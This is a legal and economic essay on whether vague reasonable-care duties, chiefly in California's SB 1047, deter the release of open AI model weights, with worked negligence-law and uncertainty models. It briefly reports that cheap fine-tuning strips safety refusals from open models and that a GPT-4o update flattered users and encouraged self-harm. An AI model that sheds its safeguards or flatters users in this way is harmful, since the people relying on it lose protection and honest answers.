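# Vague reasonable-care duties and the decision to release AI model weights

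## Open weights, reasonable care and the claim that vagueness deters release

A duty of reasonable care is a legal obligation to act as a reasonable person would in the same situation. Legislators in the United States have proposed this duty for companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, so that a company would have to answer in court if its carelessness contributed to a catastrophe. The duty is deliberately vague because no statute can list every precaution it covers. A judge or jury decides after the harm whether the company did enough. In 2024, critics of one such proposal, California's Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), argued that this vagueness would stop companies from publishing their models for anyone to download.

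### Open-weight release and hosted access

An AI model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. With hosted access, the developer (the company that trains the model) keeps the weights on its own servers, and users send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify them. People often call such models "open source", but according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most of their developers hold back the training code and data, and Meta also attaches restrictive licence terms to its Llama models.

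Publishing weights is irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this case with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published the same year and cannot recall. At the time of the comparison, users were downloading the model more than 3 million times a month. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their copies, which deters casual misusers, but copies on private machines stay in use, and a corrected version reaches only the people who choose to install it.

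The developer can also no longer see what people do with the model. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for signs of misuse and close accounts. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this, and it cannot trace a particular misuse to its source, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their account has some force as an admission because the Chinese open-weight developer Z.ai co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation.

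Other people can remove the safeguards, too. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks requests about weapons, and a user who runs the model at home can leave the filter out. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo this. Lermen and colleagues did so with Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The same paper cites Zhan and colleagues, who removed similar protections from a hosted model through its fine-tuning API. Hosting is therefore not a complete defence, although a host can close that route when it notices. Removing safeguards is harder with the largest models, which Tse and colleagues note take substantial hardware and skill to run and fine-tune. They expect misuse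 of those models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which holds up better against tampering, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model.

Releasing weights gives up this control but brings benefits that hosted access cannot fully match. Researchers can study an open-weight model's internals, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of minority languages can adapt the model to their needs. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that many companies can host the same model, and their competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. Much of this value goes to people other than the developer. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded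 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended that government build the capacity to monitor them. The stakes have risen since then. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the leading closed ones by only several months, and some models might enable acute misuse if developers published their weights, even with safeguards in place.

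### Negligence and the Hand formula

Reasonable care is the standard of negligence, the part of civil law that requires people to compensate those they carelessly injure. A claimant has to prove four things, which *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists as duty, breach, causation and actual injury. If criminals used a published model to shut down a power grid, the grid's owner would have to show that the developer owed it a duty of care, that the developer failed to take a precaution a reasonable developer would have taken, that this failure caused the attack to succeed, and that the owner suffered a loss.

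Courts judge breach objectively. They ask whether a reasonable person in the same circumstances would have taken the missing precaution, so a defendant's good intentions are no excuse. The reasoning of *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) implies that the known tendency of AI models to behave erratically is no excuse either. Professionals must meet the higher standard of a prudent expert in their field, and *Operational Agency* (2026) applies that standard to AI developers. Following industry practice is some evidence of care, but it is not conclusive. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) gives the example of a 1932 case in which a US court faulted a tugboat for lacking a working radio receiver, although tugboats commonly went without one.

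A widely taught way of making "reasonable" more exact is the Hand formula, which the US judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 in a case about a barge that sank in New York Harbor. Let B be the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P is best read as the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability.

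Suppose a developer is about to publish a model. A month of extra testing, including repairs to any problems found, would cost $2 million and lower the chance that the release leads to a $500 million disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The expected saving is 0.005 × $500 million, or $2.5 million. That is more than the testing costs, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If expert witnesses persuade the jury that the testing would have lowered the chance only to 0.7%, the expected saving drops to $1.5 million, and the same decision counts as reasonable.

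Before release, the developer can only guess at these probabilities, and a jury may later guess differently. The guessing is harder with general-purpose models, which can do so many things that, as *Unsettled Law* (2024) observes, it is unclear which measures would count as reasonable for preventing harm.

### Standards, bright-line rules and SB 1047

Reasonable care is what lawyers call a standard, a general norm that a court applies to the facts of a case, usually after the event. A bright-line rule depends on a stated fact, such as a number, so anyone can tell in advance whether it applies. "Drive with due care" is a standard, and a speed limit is a bright-line rule. However, a rule based on a number can prohibit harmless conduct and allow dangerous conduct.

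The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) combined a bright-line threshold with a duty of reasonable care. It applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. It required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from listed causes, or harms of comparable gravity. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, the most powerful open-weight model of July 2024. Anyone could therefore see that it fell below the threshold, as Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* noted that month. For a model above the threshold, no similar calculation could show in advance that a release met the duty of reasonable care.

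California's legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. He did not mention open weights or the vagueness of reasonable care, so his veto is not evidence that he accepted the critics' argument about them. SB 53, which followed in 2025, is mainly a transparency law, and Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators had given up liability provisions to get it. In September 2026, Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*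 (2026) that US Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms, in a draft that would also override state AI laws.

### Overcompliance and overdeterrence

Fear of a court's judgment can lead to two kinds of waste. One is overcompliance, which means taking more care than the level that minimises the combined cost of care and harm. (Undercompliance means taking less.) In the example above, the month of testing leaves a 1 in 200 chance of a $500 million disaster, which is an expected loss of $2.5 million. A second month of testing that costs $3 million would cost more than it saves, even if it removed all of that risk. A developer that runs it anyway, in case a jury thinks one month too little, overcomplies.

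Overdeterrence is the loss of acts whose total benefits exceed their harms. Suppose that the model, once tested, would bring the public $20 million of benefits. After $2 million of testing and $2.5 million of expected harm, publishing the weights would leave society $15.5 million better off. If the developer keeps the weights private because it fears a lawsuit, society loses that $15.5 million. By comparison, the unnecessary second month of testing would have wasted at most $3 million.

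### The critics' argument in four premises

Brooks (2024) makes the critics' case most clearly, in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*. Ben Brooks was an interested party, as he was then head of public policy at Stability AI, the company known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. His article appeared on 23 August 2024, one day after the last amendments that LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists for the bill.

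Brooks made two separate complaints about the bill. The first was that no open-weight developer could meet some of its demands, such as reliably attributing a model's actions to it. He compared this to making a paper company monitor what its customers write. Making the demands more precise would not resolve that complaint. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, makes a more general version of it: too many proposals assume that one company controls a model's distribution and everything that happens downstream. Brooks's second complaint was that the bill was vague. This complaint bears on any duty of reasonable care, whatever else a statute contains, and it rests on four premises.

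1. A developer cannot know before release what care a court will demand. Brooks called the bill's "reasonable" and "appropriate" standards "hazy", and wrote that a jury would decide what they meant in practice, and only at trial. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who opposed the bill, told an audience in July 2024 that he would have a hard time knowing what he needed to do to comply.

2. A developer in that position takes more care than the law requires. Brooks went straight from uncertainty to its result, that few if any developers would choose to release open models. Understanding AI filled in the step between. Big companies and their lawyers are cautious, and if a law has several possible readings, some of which carry millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer will advise the client to play safe.

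3. For weights, the extra care available is to withhold them. A company that hosts its model can respond to legal worry by degrees, with stricter filters, closer checks on customers or a temporary withdrawal. A developer that publishes weights has to take all its care beforehand, and it remains exposed to whatever others do to the model later. Brooks wrote that developers could not give the assurances he thought the bill demanded "without restricting access to models altogether". The July article came to a similar view of an earlier draft, under which developers had to give "reasonable assurance" about fine-tuned versions of their models as well as the originals.

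4. Some of the releases lost would have done more good than harm. Brooks expected that, as training budgets grew, several benign models would come within the bill's scope, and that independent developers, researchers and startups would suffer when companies kept them closed. Understanding AI offered an analogy with trucks, which a bomber can fill with fertiliser and diesel fuel. A manufacturer that had to certify that nobody would do so might have to stop selling trucks. Open models could likewise help attackers break into computer systems and help defenders audit them, perhaps defenders more.

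If all four premises hold, a vague duty of reasonable care overdeters open-weight release. Premises 1 to 3 support only the prediction that developers will withhold some weights they could lawfully release. Premise 4 adds that this is a loss to society.

The argument can fail at any of its four premises. Premise 1 is weaker if courts and standard-setting bodies give developers enough guidance in advance. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) leans this way. It argues that reasonable care has hundreds of years of precedent behind it and already binds AI developers, so SB 1047 would have burdened open release only where existing law did not. Premise 2 is a claim about behaviour, and some developers may respond to an unclear duty by taking no more care than before, or less. Premise 3 would be false if precautions short of withholding the weights could satisfy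 a cautious lawyer. Casper and colleagues discuss two candidates, filtering training data and releasing a model in stages to gradually wider groups. Premise 4 fails for any model so dangerous that a careful developer would have withheld it anyway. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supported the bill, took this position and held that any release it stopped deserved to be stopped. The July article accepted his point for truly existential risks but found it much more doubtful for ordinary ones.

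## What SB 1047 required and what it left uncertain

The critics' first premise was that a developer cannot know before release what care a court will demand. Whether this was true of SB 1047 depends largely on the bill's wording. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI laws, reproduces the final text. A developer could have checked whether it met some of the duties using arithmetic or dates, but only a court could have settled what others required.

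### Who the bill covered

Under the bill, a company would have become a "developer" by training a model with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or by fine-tuning such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, the Government Operations Agency, a state body, would have updated the computing thresholds every year. The agency could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

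The only imprecise part of these thresholds was the cost, because the developer had to make a reasonable estimate of it from average cloud-computing prices. Even so, a company could calculate this before it began training. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing threshold, so the bill would at first have covered very few companies, or none. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in open-source AI developers, expected this to change quickly. In a letter to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, it cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer starting at 38% of the threshold, the level of Llama 3.1 405B, would have crossed it in about eight months.

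In his veto message, Newsom attacked the bill's size and cost thresholds, the one boundary that any developer could identify in advance. He warned that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He wanted a framework based on evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

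### What a covered developer had to do

Section 22603 contained the main duties. Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to describe the developer's tests and how they accounted for changes people might make to the model after training. The developer then had to publish the protocol, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and follow it as written.

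Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. It also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place and to ensure that people could trace the model's actions back to the model. Brooks thought no open-weight developer could meet the tracing requirement. Under the final wording, the developer had to do this only "to the extent reasonably possible", so a developer that could not trace copies on private machines had a fair defence.

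The bill also required the developer to re-evaluate its safeguards every year and have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report any safety incident to California's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning of it.

A separate clause prohibited developers from making a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The earlier wording was that developers must "refrain" from such releases, but the Assembly committee replaced the word because it arguably required only that they try their best.

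The ban was the part of the bill that mattered most to a company deciding whether to publish weights, but it was also the least defined. The duty of reasonable care covered what the developer did, while the ban covered the risk that remained afterwards, so a developer could take every sensible precaution and still break the law by releasing the weights. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide favourable to the bill, explained an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable". This does not settle whether a 1 in 200 chance of a $500 million disaster, the risk left after testing in the earlier example, would be too much. The bill listed factors for judging reasonable care but did not apply them to the ban.

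### Penalties, damages and injunctions

Only the Attorney General could enforce the bill, except in whistleblower cases. A court could impose a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for any later violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the limits would have been $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could seek these penalties only if the violation had killed or injured someone, damaged or taken property, or created an imminent threat to public safety.

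The other remedies had no such condition. They included injunctions (court orders to do or stop doing something), damages with no stated ceiling, and punitive damages, which in California require clear and convincing proof of oppression, fraud or malice. An honest mistake about how much testing was enough would not normally meet that standard.

Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek penalties only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred, but this condition did not apply to injunctions. Some commentators misdescribed these powers. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the Attorney General could now sue only for an injunction, and only after an event. Brookings wrote that the condition applied to any suit. Anthropic (2024), which makes the Claude models, read the text more accurately in a letter to Newsom on 21 August, warning that the state could still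 enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, explains in his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. This limit offers less reassurance to a company about to publish weights than to one that hosts its model, because nobody can take back published weights. If the Attorney General thought an open-weight model dangerous, the argument for an injunction before release would be unusually strong.

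The bill also voided any contract term that shifted liability under it to other people in exchange for access to the developer's products. A licence that made downloaders liable for everything they did with the weights would therefore not have protected an open-weight developer from the Attorney General.

### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The standard changed several times in 2024. Under the March version, which the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed, a developer had to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability. It had to certify its answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not exclude the possibility, it had to adopt a set of safeguards.

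By June, a developer seeking an exemption had to give "reasonable assurance", still before training, that its model was safe enough to qualify. The California Chamber of Commerce pointed out that a developer had to train and test a model to learn whether it qualified, but could not start training without knowing. The Assembly committee removed the exemption and required every covered developer to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk.

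Opponents concentrated on that phrase, which the bill defined only as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which build or host open models, called the definition open-ended and asked legislators to work out a better one with the open-source community. Andreessen Horowitz conceded that lawsuits would give the words meaning over time, but argued that the uncertainty would chill AI development in the short term, which it considered the most important period.

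In a July letter to the Assembly, Anthropic (2024) worried instead that the state would enforce safety standards before anyone knew which measures worked. Anthropic had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It proposed that companies write their own protocols and answer for them mainly after a catastrophe, when the quality of the protocol would help a court decide whether the company had exercised reasonable care.

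A committee passed SB 1047 with amendments on 15 August, and the Assembly amended the text on 19 August, according to FastDemocracy. The amendments replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout, listed factors for judging it and removed the penalty of perjury. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) described them as an attempt to make the bill more palatable to the industry.

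Calvin explained the change by saying that models can behave in unexpected ways and developers cannot foresee every harm, so the bill should focus on testing and reducing risk. Mowshowitz, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that nobody would have to "prove" anything. Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain of this. Brooks, writing after the amendments, still found the standards vague.

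The Brookings article judged that the net result of moving from reasonable assurance to reasonable care was probably less rigour about safety and more certainty about the law. That comparison is plausible, since courts had much less practice with reasonable assurance. However, a developer could learn from the precedents on reasonable care only how a court would reason, not what it would conclude about a model's weights, because no court had decided such a case.

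### How much care would have been enough

Section 22606(b) told courts what to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour of its work to investigate, document and manage the risk of critical harm.

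All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". A developer could write a good protocol, follow it to the letter and pass its audit, and a court could still find that it had failed to take reasonable care. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively enough for a third party to check whether the developer had met them, but whether those requirements were good enough would remain open to dispute until a court ruled.

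State guidance might have narrowed the gap. The Government Operations Agency had until 1 January 2027 to publish guidance on preventing unreasonable risks, including more specific requirements under section 22603, but penalties could apply to violations from 1 January 2026. A developer that released a model in the year between might have had no state guidance. Even after publication, developers only had to "consider" the guidance, and following it did not guarantee protection. Audits would also begin in 2026, a year before the binding rules for auditors were due. Anthropic pointed out that auditors would have to measure compliance with every requirement in the bill, including "reasonable care".

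The way lawyers argue negligence cases adds to the difficulty. The law professor Mark Grady explained in *Untaken Precautions* (1989) that the claimant names a particular precaution the defendant left out, and the court asks whether it was worth taking, usually without working out an ideal level of care to compare the defendant's conduct with. A developer with a hundred safety measures therefore has to guess which omitted precaution a lawyer will name after a disaster. It might be another month of testing, stricter filtering of the training data, or hosting the model instead of publishing its weights.

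Suppose a lawyer names the decision to publish as the failure to take reasonable care. In the earlier example, releasing a tested model would bring the public $20 million of benefits and carry $2.5 million of expected harm. If a court counts all those benefits as the burden of withholding the weights, publishing was reasonable. If it counts only what the developer itself would have lost, say $1 million, withholding looks like a precaution the developer should have taken, because it would have cost less than the expected harm. Courts can weigh the social value of a defendant's conduct, so the wider count has better support in US negligence law. But all four factors in the bill concern how the developer managed risk, and none mentions the benefits of a release, so a developer could not be sure that a court would give those benefits full weight.

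### Which developers set the comparison

The third factor compared the developer's protocol, "in quality and implementation", with those of developers of comparably powerful models, regardless of how those developers made their models available. According to Anthropic's July letter, the companies that had already adopted similar frameworks were Anthropic itself, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a startup that builds AI for programming. None of them published the weights of its most powerful models in 2024.

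A protocol for a hosted model can rely on controls that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. If a court compared such a protocol item by item with an open-weight developer's, the open-weight developer's would look weaker, no matter how thorough its testing had been.

A court could also compare only what each developer did before release, and an open-weight developer might do better on that comparison. Or it might reason that a developer who will lose all control at release should do more beforehand than one who can correct mistakes later. The bill's wording allows each of these approaches. The comparison would also have changed if several open-weight developers had crossed the threshold, because it would then have included their protocols.

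Ordinary negligence law has a similar problem with custom, an industry's usual practice. The tugboat case showed that a defendant can follow custom and still be careless. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein were more concerned about defendants who depart from it. In *Torts and Innovation* (2008), they argued that courts' reliance on custom favours conventional technology, because a company that does something new loses the protection custom gives to others. On their reasoning, the factor in SB 1047 would have counted against open-weight release of the most powerful models, where hosting was the norm. It would have mattered much less for smaller models, which companies routinely published and the bill did not cover.

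### Judging a release after a disaster

People who know that an accident happened tend to think it was likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, tested its effect on judgments of negligence. One group of participants imagined a hearing about whether a city should take a precaution against a flood that might damage a riverside property. A second group considered parallel evidence as a trial, after the flood had happened. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precaution. Most of the second group found the city negligent for not taking it, and they also gave higher estimates of the flood's probability. A procedure meant to reduce the bias made no significant difference.

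The participants were ordinary people rather than real jurors in a long trial, and a flood is easier to imagine than an AI catastrophe. But professional training does not seem to remove the bias. Chris Guthrie, Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich found it among federal magistrate judges in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001).

A small bias can change the result under the Hand formula. In the earlier example, skipping the month of testing was negligent if testing would have lowered the chance of disaster by 0.5 percentage points, but reasonable if it would have lowered it by only 0.3. A jury that knows the disaster happened may lean towards the higher figure, and nobody can measure the reduction accurately enough to prove the jury wrong.

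Two of the bill's requirements would have affected this bias in opposite ways. The developer had to keep detailed test records, which could show a court what it had reasonably believed before release. It also had to state every year what critical harms the model might reasonably cause or enable, and how its protocol might fail to prevent them. After a disaster, the Attorney General could present an honest statement as proof that the developer had foreseen it. Andreessen Horowitz predicted that an earlier version of this requirement would lead lawyers to have companies list every risk they could think of, which would make the statements less useful.

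The August amendments limited penalties largely to cases where harm had happened or was imminent. Developers had asked for this because they feared that officials would impose untested standards too early. But the change also made hindsight more important, because courts would usually judge a developer's care already knowing the outcome.

### Copies that other people change

The bill dealt with copies of a model through the term "covered model derivative", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software and copies changed in ways unrelated to fine-tuning. The wording on fine-tuned copies was strange. The official text from the California Legislature counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

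Read literally, the definition of a derivative left out nearly all fine-tuning. Somebody who spent $200 removing a model's refusals, as Lermen and colleagues did with Llama 2, would not have produced a derivative. The drafters probably did not intend this. The section-by-section summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version of a covered model, and the bill required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. A court could also have avoided the problem by finding that the original model "materially enabled" the harm. The protocol had to address changes after training, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The duty probably reached cheap fine-tuning by strangers, but a developer could not have been sure.

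The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could answer for such changes. Its analysis cited leaked figures, which the committee admitted might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small chunks of text that models process. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or about one 65-millionth of the original training text. The committee noted that the draft made the original developer responsible for its model's safety through far larger amounts of fine-tuning, and wrote that it was "not clear that this is possible".

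The final bill required only reasonable care, a lighter standard. But if a small amount of fine-tuning can defeat any safeguard, a court has to decide what a careful developer would do about it. The court might accept that the developer did what it could, for example by filtering the training data and testing fine-tuned versions before release, or it might conclude that a careful developer would have kept the weights private. Brookings accepted that a jury could find it careless to release a dangerously capable model without restrictions, and reported that committed people could remove the safeguards from open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

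Some organizations also disputed whether developers should carry this responsibility at all. The Chamber of Commerce thought liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. Anthropic answered a similar comparison in its July letter. It agreed that courts should not blame a laptop's manufacturer if a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack, because the manufacturer could not realistically prevent it, but argued that AI developers can train their models to refuse. This is a good argument for hosted models but a weaker one for open weights, where a user can remove the refusals. After release, an open-weight developer is in roughly the same position as the laptop manufacturer, though before release it can still decide how dangerous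 a model to publish.

The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer controlled. Andreessen Horowitz and others had complained that developers would need a "kill switch" for models already on other people's machines, a complaint with some basis in the July text. The August amendments also confirmed that a developer would not be responsible for harm that its model had not materially enabled. The reporting duty remained uncertain. Reportable incidents included the "critical failure" of controls that limit people's ability to modify a model, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and the text did not make clear when a developer would have to report this.

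### Whether negligence law already applied

Supporters answered complaints about vagueness by saying that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care and that the bill made it clearer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis traced that duty to section 1714(a) of the California Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Anthropic told Newsom that the bill "clarifies existing tort law", the body of civil law that includes negligence. The section-by-section summary, Calvin and the Brookings article made much the same argument.

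This is sound as an answer about the standard itself. Without SB 1047, a developer sued over a catastrophe would still have faced a claimant looking for precautions the developer had not taken and a jury that knew the outcome, but it would have had no list of factors and no promise of state guidance. The bill would therefore have given developers slightly more information about how much care is enough.

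Supporters had a weaker case that existing law made a developer liable for what strangers did with its model. Anthropic treated this as an open question in its letters. In July it inferred a developer's duty to investigate catastrophic misuse from its own contention that developers can in principle train AI systems to avoid destructive behaviour, rather than citing settled law. It also described the bill as "strengthening and clarifying" tort law. In August it wrote that the bill would "ensure" that developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse, which implies that existing law did not already settle the matter. In its analysis of a later bill, AB 316, the California Legislature warned that defendants might argue under existing tort law that an AI system had acted independently and that they were therefore not to blame.

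Removing legal uncertainty can make a law a stronger deterrent, which matters for the critics' argument about vagueness. For a developer that expected to escape liability in 2024 on the ground that a criminal had caused the harm, SB 1047 would have made the legal position clearer but raised the expected liability. If the developer then kept its weights private, the cause would have been the greater liability, not vagueness.

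The claim that the bill only clarified existing law is least convincing on remedies. Andreessen Horowitz was right that the scale of SB 1047's penalties, its yearly audits and its ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk went beyond tort law. It was less persuasive in arguing that developers already faced little liability because their contracts with users usually rule out negligence claims for purely economic losses. The owner of a wrecked power grid or the family of someone killed would be claiming for physical harm and would have signed no contract with the developer.

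Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, when California's general duty of ordinary care, which is older and vaguer than the duty in SB 1047, was already in force. An unclear duty of care therefore does not always stop a company from publishing the weights of its best model. This is only a mild test, though, because a developer that thinks a catastrophe is unlikely has little reason to worry about being held liable for one. In June 2024 the Assembly committee had considered whether GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, could cause a critical harm, and had thought it possible but unlikely.

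## How an uncertain standard changes the care people take

The critics' second premise was that a developer who cannot tell how much care a court will demand takes more care than the law requires. Economists and lawyers have studied how people respond to such uncertainty since the 1980s, and their main result is that it can lead people to take either more care or less. *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1984) discussed the idea for lawyers. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, set out the mathematics.

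Calfee and Craswell's basic model describes a risk-neutral party, which cares only about its average cost and not about how much that cost could vary. It also assumes full damages, meaning that a party a court finds careless pays for all the harm that followed, including harm that care would not have prevented. Calfee and Craswell measured the harmful activity, such as the sparks a railway throws onto neighbouring fields. The version below measures care instead, which reverses the signs but doesn't change the results.

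### Two opposite effects

Let x be the money a developer spends on care before a release, and H(x) the expected harm that remains. Each extra dollar of care reduces expected harm, but by less than the dollar before. The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes x + H(x). At that level, one more dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm.

Suppose the developer knows that the court will require exactly x*. It pays no damages if it spends x*, but it pays for all the resulting harm if it spends slightly less. The developer therefore spends exactly x*, as the law intends.

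Now suppose it does not know what the court will require. Let G(x) be the chance that the required level turns out to be x or less, so that a developer who spent x escapes liability. Let g(x) be the density of that distribution, which measures how quickly the chance of escaping rises as the developer spends more. The developer then chooses x to minimise its own expected cost:

x + [1 − G(x)] × H(x)

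Spending another dollar on care saves the developer money in two ways. First, it reduces the expected harm, H(x). The developer pays for harm only if the court finds it careless, which has probability 1 − G(x), so it counts only that fraction of the reduction. This dilution effect weakens its incentive to take care. Second, the dollar raises the chance of escaping liability by g(x), and escaping saves the developer all of H(x). This safety-margin effect strengthens the incentive.

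At x*, a dollar of care prevents a dollar of harm, so the developer's saving from one more dollar is

1 − G(x*) + g(x*) × H(x*)

It spends beyond x* if this saving is more than the dollar it costs, that is, if

g(x*) × H(x*) > G(x*)

If the inequality is reversed, the developer spends less than x*. The left side is the safety-margin effect and the right side is the dilution effect. If the developer had to pay only for the harm that permitted conduct would have avoided, the left side would be zero and uncertainty could only reduce care.

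### A worked example

If H(x) = 100e^(−x/10), with amounts in millions of dollars, the expected harm is $100 million with no care, and each extra $1 million of care removes roughly a tenth of what remains. The efficient level x* is 10 × ln 10, or about $23 million, which leaves $10 million of expected harm.

Suppose courts are right on average, so that the level of care they require follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on x*, or $23 million. A developer that spends x* then has an even chance of avoiding liability. The standard deviation measures how vague the duty is. If it is $4 million, the required level falls between $19 million and $27 million about two-thirds of the time. If it is $16 million, that range widens to between $7 million and $39 million.

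A developer has spent $23 million on care and is deciding whether to spend another $100,000. The extra care would prevent $100,000 of expected harm, which the developer counts as $50,000 because it has an even chance of paying. With a standard deviation of $4 million, the extra spending also raises its chance of escaping liability by about one percentage point, which is worth $100,000 (1% of $10 million). The total gain is $150,000, so the developer spends the money. With a standard deviation of $16 million, the chance of escape rises by only a quarter of a point, worth $25,000. The total gain is then $75,000, so the developer does not spend the money and would rather cut back.

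The table shows where the developer ends up for different degrees of vagueness, with amounts in millions of dollars.

| Standard deviation of the required care | Care the developer takes | Chance that the court accepts it | Care plus expected damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no uncertainty) | 23.0 | 100% | 23.0 |
| 1 | 24.6 | 94% | 25.1 |
| 2.5 | 25.3 | 82% | 26.7 |
| 4 | 24.9 | 68% | 27.6 |
| 8 | 23.0 | 50% | 28.0 |
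| 16 | 20.8 | 45% | 27.7 |

A slightly vague standard leads the developer to take too much care, because a little extra spending greatly improves its odds of avoiding liability. When the standard is very vague, the developer takes too little care, because verdicts are so scattered that a little more care hardly changes the odds, and it expects to escape liability about half the time anyway. If its chance of paying damages were fixed at one half regardless of its care, only the dilution effect would remain and it would spend just $16 million.

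The switch comes at a standard deviation of about $8 million. For any normal distribution centred on x*, it comes when the standard deviation is about 0.8 times H(x*), the expected harm that remains after efficient care. Calfee and Craswell similarly concluded that, for symmetrical distributions in general, people are most likely to take too little care when efficient care removes nearly all of the risk, because being found careless then carries little expected liability.

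In this example, a vague standard adds little to the total cost as long as the developer still releases the model. Care and harm together cost $33 million at best, and vagueness adds no more than about $0.3 million to that in any row of the table. The developer's own costs can rise much more, from $23 million under a certain standard to as much as $28 million under an uncertain one, because it takes care and still sometimes pays damages.

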